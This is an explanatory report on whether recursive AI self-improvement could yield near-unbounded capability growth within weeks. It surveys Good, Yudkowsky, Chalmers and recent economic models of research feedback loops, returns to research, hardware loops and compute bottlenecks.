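# Could self-improving AI produce near-unbounded growth in weeks, and does a small chance of it justify concern?

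## The claim and its parts

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more with the next round. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists minor existing examples: researchers have used AI to find better methods for training neural networks, design a faster procedure for multiplying matrices and write code for new AI systems. The strong claim is that this process could produce near-unbounded growth in AI capabilities within weeks. Some people add that even a small chance of this justifies acting now, because so much would be at stake.

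### Good's argument

The statistician Irving John Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

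Good had held some version of this view for years. The timeline of early ideas about AI risk in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to a text Good wrote in 1959. The timeline also records Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. Good (1962) described a route in which people build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. After that, he thought, there would be giant strides every month on problems such as those of medicine. The 1965 argument includes no such estimate of speed, and its premises don't determine one.

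The argument also needs the design process to repeat, a step that Good left unstated and Ord spells out. One AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than its predecessor. Even this is not enough for an explosion, because the gains may shrink. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, the next gain is 5 per cent, and every later gain is half the one before. Each machine is better than its designer, yet the chain never gets more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), quotes Good's sentence and objects more generally that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the loop meets a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits progress because nothing else can replace it. Good may still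 have been right that an explosion would follow, but his word "unquestionably" was too strong.

### The name of the process

Good named the outcome but had no special term for the process. Ord credits the term "recursive self-improvement" to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length text on how to build an AI that benefits people. Yudkowsky writes of "recursive self-enhancement" in the early chapters. "Recursive self-improvement" is in the glossary, under "seed AI", his term for an AI designed to understand and improve itself. Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious, and think Yudkowsky popularised the phrase and plausibly coined it.

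Yudkowsky called Eurisko, an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, the first truly self-enhancing AI, while noting that it had no general intelligence. It consisted mostly of rules of thumb that could rewrite other rules, including the rules that did the rewriting. Many of the new rules crashed, and Eurisko discarded them and carried on. No explosion followed, so self-modification alone is clearly not enough to cause one.

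Later writers have used "recursive self-improvement" both more broadly and more narrowly. Cunningham and colleagues found that some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology in human history, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord uses it for the whole range, from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes loops that soon fizzle out. The rest of this report uses Ord's broad meaning, so someone who says that recursive self-improvement has begun is describing how AI companies work, not predicting an explosion.

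### Four claims, and a fifth

The strong claim joins four claims, and each of them could be true or false on its own:

- AI research becomes automated.
- The loop then sustains its own acceleration, so that progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or computing hardware.
- Growth continues through many orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten.
- All this takes weeks.

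Automation and acceleration are the easiest parts of the claim to separate, but writers on the subject have often confused them. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable when AI systems can make improvements on their own that at least equal those of human researchers, at the same cost. Even then, companies might keep human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption. And if every discovery makes the next one much harder, progress at a fully automated laboratory could keep slowing. Progress could also accelerate without full automation. In the growth equation that Cunningham and colleagues use, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration depends on the strength of the whole feedback loop, which can include a fixed number of human researchers.

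An acceleration can also be short. The loop may weaken as computing hardware or data becomes scarce. Cunningham and colleagues expect such changes and think it likely that a growth spurt at one time would not last forever. AI systems might become ten times as capable at an increasing rate and then stop improving near some ceiling. But growth can also go very far without accelerating. A quantity that doubles every year for thirty years grows about a billionfold, or nine orders of magnitude, at a constant percentage rate.

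"Near-unbounded" growth has to mean something like growth by a great many orders of magnitude before any limit takes effect. Some mathematical models of the self-improvement loop reach infinity at a finite date, but Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Researchers who use such models generally expect reality to depart from them before that date, but hope the models describe a long stretch of the growth before then.

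Whether this growth could happen in weeks depends on the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the improved system that does the next round of research. If a round takes three months, not even one can finish in six weeks, however large the gain from each. Fast progress does not require self-sustaining acceleration. Ord describes a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the progress curve. The world would then get a decade of ordinary AI progress every year, and he thinks this alone would bring many of the dangers.

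A fifth claim, that the result would be a catastrophe, often accompanies these four. Good, however, opened his paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The Singularity Institute, which published Yudkowsky's text, later wrote that its job was not to predict whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly, because trying to intervene would be pointless if the outcome were predetermined. It worried about an AI that was indifferent to people rather than malicious, since such an AI might use the scarce resources they depend on for something else.

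*Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, attributes the basic risk to machines that do not share human values, and treats a sudden transition to machine control as making that risk worse. Evidence that AI could improve very quickly is therefore some reason for worry, but it does not show what the resulting systems would do. A disaster could also come from AI that took twenty years to arrive.

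### What writers mean by "intelligence explosion"

The phrase "intelligence explosion" has no settled meaning, so readers can easily mistake an estimate of one part of the strong claim for an estimate of the whole. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. This definition is exact and useful inside a model, but a thousandfold improvement in a month would not meet it if growth then levelled off.

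In the same month, September 2026, the AI governance research organisation GovAI published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Alan Chan and many co-authors, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" in a much milder sense, to mean years of AI progress happening in months or less. Five years' worth of progress that arrived in six months and then stopped would be an explosion by this definition, but not by Cunningham and colleagues'.

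Other definitions differ in what is supposed to speed up. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe human-level AI leading fairly rapidly to systems that far surpass humans. In a 2023 survey reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Are We Close to an Intelligence Explosion?*, machine-learning researchers were asked about a feedback loop that would make technological progress more than ten times faster over less than five years. Researchers who thought this likely were not thereby predicting infinite capabilities or a timescale of weeks. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, narrow the question to software, arguing that software improvements could plausibly keep accelerating AI progress even if the stock of hardware stayed constant.

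From here on, "intelligence explosion" has the milder sense used by Chan and his co-authors: automated AI research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. People could recognise such an event if it happened. "Singular growth" is Ord's term for growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in a mathematical model. The strong claim falls between the two, with growth that is finite but much larger and faster than an intelligence explosion requires.

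### Where "weeks" falls

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified AI "takeoffs" by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

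Weeks fall in the gap between Bostrom's fast and moderate takeoffs. The speed of a takeoff matters because it determines how much people can do in the meantime. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to these ideas for general readers, illustrates a slow takeoff with fifty years in which some humans are still smarter than the machines, enough time to test and retest the machines' programming and to build institutions. In a few weeks, people might notice what was happening and perhaps switch something off, but few legislatures could pass a law. So for practical purposes, weeks are closer to Bostrom's fast takeoff than to his moderate one.

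His bands and the strong claim also have different end points. A takeoff ends when a system becomes superintelligent, and that system might still be far from any ultimate limit. So someone can expect a takeoff of a few weeks and still reject near-unbounded growth.

### Who holds which version

Yudkowsky made the clearest assertion of something like the strong claim in 2001. In a table of assumptions, he describes a "hard takeoff" as one that reaches superintelligence in "weeks or hours" (in the glossary it is days or hours). He recommended planning for this because it was the hardest case to make safe, but he also said that an ultrarapid takeoff was "actually the most likely scenario". He expected the first AI to pass human level in this way to have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. His forecast was about a program that redesigns its own mind. He made it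 some twenty years before the present generation of AI systems, and it should not be taken as a summary of what researchers think now.

More recent work supports slower versions of the claim. Chan and his co-authors write that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback loop "could radically accelerate AI progress", and they urge governments to prepare. Their "months or less" could include weeks, but compressing some years of progress into that time falls far short of near-unbounded growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider technology as a whole and say that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress over a few years.

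Cunningham and colleagues estimate, by a rough calculation, that the feedback loops are currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening. They conclude that their model "does not rule out" such acceleration in the near future. Self-sustaining acceleration is only one part of the strong claim, and further argument would be needed to show growth through many orders of magnitude in weeks. Ord is similarly cautious, but on the grounds that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve.

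### "Even if it is unlikely"

People who think the strong claim improbable may still think it worth acting on, usually because they reason from expected value. This is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a traveller has a 5 per cent chance of losing a £400 phone, the expected loss is 0.05 × £400, or £20. Someone who goes by expected value will pay £12 to insure the phone but not £30, even though the phone very probably won't be lost. A £40,000 violin with a 1-in-2,000 chance of loss has the same expected loss, because losing it is a hundred times less likely but a hundred times worse.

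Yudkowsky applied this arithmetic to AI in 2001. He compared an AI that runs a city's traffic, with a few million lives in its charge, to an AI far beyond human ability whose actions would affect billions of people and the whole future of humanity. On a strict calculation, he wrote, a 0.1 per cent chance of the more powerful AI should weigh as much as the certainty of the traffic controller. He did not accept the strict calculation, but he concluded from it that preparation should take account of the stakes as well as the probabilities. Near-unbounded growth in weeks may be unlikely, but if it happened and went wrong, the loss could include everyone alive and all later generations. By the same reasoning, even a small probability of it makes for a large expected loss, and reducing that probability is worth a good deal of effort now. When the probabilities are vanishingly small, this reasoning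 leads to a puzzle philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

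## When AI research can sustain its own acceleration

The strong claim is right only if AI research keeps speeding up once AI systems do most of it. Good assumed it would. The philosopher David Chalmers later wrote out the argument premise by premise, which makes the doubtful step easier to find, and economists have since expressed that step as an equation with a threshold.

### Chalmers's argument

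Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

- There will be AI before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

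Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. He makes an exception for "defeaters", which are anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to halt the research.

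He supports the first premise in two ways. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on whether people can easily improve the method that produces AI. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but does not meet this condition, because getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Simulating a brain may not meet it either, because a more exact copy of a brain is not more intelligent. Machine learning is more promising, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

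The first two premises, if true, lead only to a machine somewhat more intelligent than any human. The third premise says that such a machine will lead to AI++, and Chalmers argues for it by mathematical induction. The first machine that is more intelligent than its designer exceeds that designer by some amount. If each machine can design a successor that exceeds it by at least the same amount, enough generations will lead to AI++. This condition depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the "most crucial assumption" in the argument.

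The thesis could fail in several ways. The gains might shrink, as in the chain of machines that never gets more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Chalmers replies that the thesis does not have to hold for all possible systems or continue indefinitely. If a hundred steps are enough for superintelligence, it only has to hold for those steps within one family of systems. That is a much weaker requirement, but whether AI research meets it is an empirical question that induction cannot settle. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has overcome the case against it.

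The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Suppose that four successive machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on an intelligence test, so that each scores twice as high as its designer. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score about 2, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9, and each percentage gain is smaller than the last. Chalmers accepts that the argument fails on some scales, and asks for a scale that fits ordinary judgements of intelligence reasonably well.

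Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on intelligence. It requires a self-amplifying ability, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Programming might be one. It also requires that some other ability people care about rises along with the first. He thinks the ability to do science is more likely to do so than the capacity to be happy. This version is easier to test, because researchers can choose a self-amplifying quantity with a natural scale and measure its growth. Economists have mostly chosen the efficiency of AI software.

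### The Jones equation

Algorithmic efficiency (A) measures how little computation is needed to reach a given level of AI capability, so A doubles when the computation needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By 2026, algorithmic progress had cut the training computation needed to match its performance by a factor of about 700, so by this measure A had doubled between nine and ten times.

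The usual model of how A grows comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe technology in general:

rate of improvement of A = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because teams working at the same time will sometimes make the same discovery, and larger groups are harder to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as much progress per month.

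The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is clearer if both sides are divided by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ ÷ A^β

If the number of researchers stays the same and β is above zero, the growth rate falls as A rises, because the easy discoveries have already been made. Cunningham and colleagues say studies find this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort. Ord points out that Jones's own explanation of long-run growth involved a feedback loop in which better technology allowed the population to grow, and a larger population made further progress possible.

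The equation also shows how fast research effort must grow for progress to hold its pace. L^λ must grow as fast as A^β, which means A doubles λ/β times each time research effort doubles. This ratio is r, the returns to research. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5, so a laboratory that doubles its research effort can keep up the pace for one and a half doublings of A before it must double its effort again.

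### When AI supplies the labour

Human researchers take decades to raise and educate. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour depends on computing hardware, C, and on how efficiently the software uses it:

L = C · A

If AI systems become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. This assumes that training and running AI systems become more efficient at the same rate, which may be only roughly true. GovAI's paper estimates that, with full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would expand this workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

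Now keep the hardware fixed and put C · A in place of L in the growth equation:

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Only the last part of the right-hand side can change, since δ and C are fixed. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so each improvement brings the next one sooner. If λ is less than β, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, A grows at a steady percentage rate. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore λ greater than β, which is the same as r greater than 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β, but his r is also above 1 in exactly these cases.)

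Doubling A doubles the AI workforce, which can then achieve r further doublings of A at the old pace. The workforce grows faster than the problems get harder when r is above 1, and more slowly when r is below 1.

This derivation assumes full automation, yet it still requires λ to be greater than β. Automation links the number of researchers to the quality of the software, but it does not by itself make ideas easier to find or prevent researchers from duplicating one another's work. Suppose that λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, and that a laboratory replaces a thousand human researchers with AI systems equivalent to a million researchers. Research immediately becomes about sixteen times as fast, since 1,000^0.4 is about 16. People living through this jump might well call it an explosion, but from then on each doubling of A would take longer than the one before.

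### A worked example

Suppose that λ − β is 0.2 and that the first doubling of A takes a month. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 87 per cent as long. The total time in months is the infinite series 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + …, which sums to about 7.7. In the model, A therefore doubles infinitely many times within about 7.7 months, which is called singular growth.

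If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before, so growth in the model slows but never stops. The table compares the two cases with the borderline case, assuming in each that the first doubling takes one month.

| λ − β | Time for each new doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 13 per cent shorter than the last | 5.8 months | 7.2 months |
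| 0 | the same as the last | 10 months | 20 months |
| −0.2 | 15 per cent longer than the last | 20 months | 8.4 years |

A small difference in the exponents therefore determines whether a millionfold gain takes seven months or more than eight years. But the cases look similar at first. The first three doublings take 2.6 months when λ − β is 0.2 and 3.5 months when it is −0.2, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide.

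The value of r shows which side of the threshold the process is on, but not how quickly it speeds up. For example, r is 1.5 when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, and 1.25 when λ is 1 and β is 0.8. Yet λ − β is 0.2 in both cases, and the doubling times shrink at the same rate.

These calculations also treat λ as constant, however large the workforce becomes. The economist Philip Trammell thinks this is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a robot factory whose managers want to double its productivity. No number of engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because someone has to identify possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably in several rounds. At any given time, only so many researchers can usefully work in parallel. Better tools for dividing and coordinating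 the work can raise this limit, but people or AI systems have to invent them.

The effect of automation then depends on how fast those tools improve. If they keep up with the growing workforce, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than the technology they help to advance, there is still a slower explosion. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. Trammell still expects that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. But on his account, an r above 1 is not enough to show that software progress would keep accelerating, because it was estimated from a period when research teams were far smaller. An r below 1 is more decisive, because his model, like the standard one, then produces no explosion with fixed hardware.

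### Adding up the loops

In the equation so far, AI does all the research or none of it. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general version that also covers the stages in between. They draw AI development as a graph, with an arrow from each input to whatever it helps to produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed.

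Two loops in this graph lead from algorithmic efficiency back to its own rate of improvement. In the direct loop, past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. In the other, called the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find more improvements to the algorithms. We can test whether progress can sustain its own acceleration by multiplying the elasticities along each loop, adding the two products and comparing the total with 1.

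Suppose the direct loop has an elasticity of 0.6. In the core loop, a one per cent rise in efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5 per cent, and a one per cent rise in capabilities raises the rate of improvement by one per cent. The core loop therefore contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which brings the total to 1.1. When A is one per cent higher, the monthly improvement is 1.1 per cent larger. This makes the improvement a larger percentage of A, so growth speeds up. If the total were 0.9, growth would slow down.

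For the fully automated Jones model, the direct loop contributes 1−β and the core loop contributes λ. Their sum is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so the two versions agree. The graph's advantage is that it doesn't require a complete theory of how people, AI systems and hardware combine in research, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt anyone has. The test requires only the elasticities at a given moment, which may change later.

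By the same rule, AI research can sometimes sustain its own acceleration without full automation. If people still do much of the research, one per cent more AI labour might add only 0.5 per cent to total research effort, so the core loop would contribute half of λ. With λ at 0.6, that contribution is 0.3. This is too little for self-sustaining acceleration if β is 0.4, although full automation would be enough. If β is 0.2, then 0.3 is already enough.

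The computer scientist Mikhail Burtsev reached a similar threshold by another route in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). The paper defines a "reproduction number" for AI progress, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease, as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds of development, and if it is below 1, the effects die away. In the fully automated Jones model, the feedback has strength λ and the difficulty grows at rate β, so the reproduction number is λ/β, which equals r.

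Burtsev stresses that fast progress is not evidence of self-amplification. In his basic model, extra hardware or staff speeds up progress but leaves the reproduction number unchanged. Similarly, doubling the hardware in the Jones model multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ but does not affect whether λ exceeds β. Conversely, a process that has just crossed the threshold may amplify too slowly for anyone to notice.

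His model also implies that companies that learn from one another can sustain acceleration together even if none could alone. Suppose each improvement at one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.5 at the other. The effects would die away within either laboratory alone, but across the two, each improvement leads to 1.2 more, so progress amplifies itself. A company could therefore correctly find its own feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration even though the industry as a whole had passed the threshold.

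### When revenue buys hardware

The analysis so far has held hardware fixed, which is reasonable over a few months. Over longer periods, better AI earns more money, and companies spend some of it on chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening within individual firms. Hardware then becomes part of the feedback loop. More chips let companies train more capable AI, run more AI researchers and carry out more experiments. Higher output can also pay for more data.

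The rule for combining these loops is more complicated, because hardware and data now accumulate alongside algorithmic efficiency, but it is still easy to apply in a simple case. Suppose that research is fully automated, r is 0.85, and new hardware goes only into training. Because r is below 1, the software loop can't sustain acceleration on its own. Suppose also that a one per cent rise in capabilities raises revenue by 0.4 per cent, that spending on hardware rises in proportion to revenue, and that one per cent more training hardware raises capabilities by 0.5 per cent. The hardware loop then adds 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. The total is 1.05, which is above 1, so progress accelerates even though neither loop could have sustained this alone.

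*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model with many research sectors, in which advances in one raise the productivity of research in others. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. That is striking given how little was automated outside software, though six years is much longer than weeks.

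In their review of the economics, Trammell and Korinek give even more weight to physical production. They find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it. They study the growth of the whole economy, which could remain slow for some time after AI software began to improve quickly.

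### Software, chip design and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops that AI could drive. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other software. In the chip-technology loop, it researches and designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips, as well as the factories that make them and the equipment for those factories.

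They expect AI to automate software first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can generate the data they need from their own staff's work. Chip design is also digital, but it depends on specialised knowledge passed from master to apprentice, and testing new hardware requires physical experiments. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots. The type of explosion would depend on how many of these feedback loops are needed.

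| Type of explosion | Loops needed | Main delay | Rough chance that progress accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | software | training a new AI system (months) | 50 per cent |
| AI-technology | software and chip technology | producing a stock of new chips (many months) | 75 per cent |
| Full-stack | all three | building new chip factories (years) | 90 per cent |

The percentages are judgements that Davidson and colleagues describe as very rough. They are also conditional on AI having already automated the work and on no obstacle such as regulation or war, so the chance of acceleration in the real world is lower. The software figure reflects estimates of r that range from below 1 to well above 1. The reasoning about chip production is simpler. If robots can build every part of the production process, including more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement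 in robot design would then push the loop above the threshold, unless raw materials became scarce faster than better technology could compensate.

So the loop most likely to sustain acceleration is also the slowest to start. A full-stack explosion might begin at roughly the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024 and take years to become extremely fast. Davidson and colleagues set no minimum speed for an explosion, so their full-stack version may not at first meet the definition of years of progress in months. If software progress slows after automation, an explosion could still come later through hardware. But near-unbounded growth within weeks would have to come almost entirely from software, unless AI first drastically shortened the delays in making chips.

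### More labour or more intelligence

Ord's more basic objection to the standard model is that A measures efficiency, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. Chalmers's conclusion was about a machine as far beyond the best human mind as that mind is beyond a mouse, and a billion AI researchers of ordinary human ability would not be such a machine. Ord proposes calling the process a labour explosion and says that the lack of a model of a true intelligence explosion is still an important gap. Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and later Hans Moravec were the first researchers to use the idea that better computing supplies more AI labour, and they also wrote about growth of this kind. Chalmers described one part of Solomonoff's discussion as a "population explosion".

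Ord thinks this makes the model something of a lower bound. AI systems could also do research that made their successors more intelligent, and the fastest route would presumably combine both kinds of improvement. That seems right, but the model may not be a lower bound if its assumptions about λ and β are too generous.

One reason for economists to prefer efficiency as a measure is that nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence. Whether progress is speeding up can depend on the scale used, and Ord gives chess as an example. Chess programs' Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, based on a player's odds of winning against a given opponent, and on that measure the same progress is exponential.

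Cunningham and colleagues' graph partly avoids this difficulty. Capabilities come between efficiency and new discoveries in the core loop, so their scale cancels out. Squaring every capability score would double the elasticity on the arrow leading into capabilities and halve the one on the arrow leading out, so their product would stay the same. The test for acceleration in algorithmic efficiency therefore doesn't depend on the choice of scale, although any claim that capabilities themselves are accelerating still does.

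Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI systems improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones keep the loop going. AI systems might become extraordinarily good at optimising software, and perhaps at mathematics and other work whose results are easy to check, while improving much more slowly at tasks for which they lack data. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate as the model describes, without a matching acceleration in AI's ability to help or harm the rest of the world.

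## What could hold the loop back

In the Jones equation, the only input to research is labour, whether from people or AI systems. AI companies also need computing hardware to test ideas, data for training, and good judgement about which ideas to try. If AI multiplies the labour while these other inputs stay fixed, progress may stop speeding up even when r is above 1. How soon that happens depends on how well extra labour can make up for the scarce inputs.

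### When one input can replace another

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily a company can replace researchers with computing. When researchers become one per cent more expensive relative to computing, a company minimising its costs will use σ per cent more computing per researcher. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a company with plenty of one can get by with little of the other. They are complements if σ is below 1, like taxis and taxi drivers, and when one is scarce, adding more of the other is nearly useless.

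The standard formula is the constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γ · E^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

F is total research effort, which replaces L in the Jones equation. E is the computing available for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight on computing, between 0 and 1. The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes a weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = E^γ · L^(1−γ).

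Suppose labour and computing for experiments both start at 1 and have equal weights. AI then multiplies labour by a thousand, while computing stays at 1.

| σ | Calculation | Research effort compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (labour replaces computing easily) | (0.5 + 0.5 × 1,000^0.5)^2 | 266 times |
| 1 | 1,000^0.5 | 32 times |
| 0.5 (labour replaces computing poorly) | 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1,000) | 2 times |

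When σ is 0.5, even infinite labour could only double research effort, and a tenfold increase in labour would already raise it to 1.8 times its starting level. The limit also depends on the weights. If computing had a weight of 0.1, research effort could rise tenfold.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how σ changes the condition for explosive growth with fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the condition is still λ > β. If σ is exactly 1, the condition becomes (1−γ)λ > β, so with equal weights r would have to be above 2. If σ is below 1, fixed hardware caps research effort, and growth can explode only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as research advances. In that case, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

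Even in the middle case, the loop is hard to sustain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives computing a weight of about two-thirds, according to the forum's automated summary. That cuts the effective value of r by two-thirds, to below 1 on the post's figures.

### Computing for experiments

Researchers usually have to test an idea to find out whether it works, and the tests use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its models. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Small tests may not show what works at a large scale, and if experiments had to grow along with the largest AI systems, the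 problem would be worse.

Whitfill and Wu were the first to try to estimate σ for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they could infer σ from how far the companies shifted from people to chips. They used two models, which gave opposite results.

In the first model, the input is raw computing. The companies spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper, which is how buyers behave when one input can replace another. The estimate of σ was 2.58. In the second model, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because the largest models grew faster than computing became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing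 share on computing, which suggests they couldn't do without it. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would add nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the models. The first relies on better data, but taking account of the size of training runs changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if the first model were correct. The data are also weak. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu estimated research computing from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The second model therefore uses training computing to explain a quantity that was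 itself calculated from training computing, and they warn that its estimate could be badly wrong. The first result is not entirely secure either, because σ fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1, when they calculated computing prices differently.

Tom Davidson replied to the general objection before Whitfill and Wu's paper came out, in a rough research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was answering the research group Epoch AI, which had cited an estimate that σ is 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, a σ of 0.7 means that AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now, however many AI researchers were added.

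Davidson thinks such estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not of faster or more intelligent ones. Economists also find higher values of σ over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever has become abundant. AI researchers who think very quickly might reorganise in days or weeks.

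He also argues that the scarce input is experiments, not computing. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on systems of a given capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the largest scale matter, which is the idea behind Whitfill and Wu's second model. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell a lot over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing. If these experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against a σ of, say, 0.7, because growth in the number of researchers over the same years could have made up for some of the shortage.

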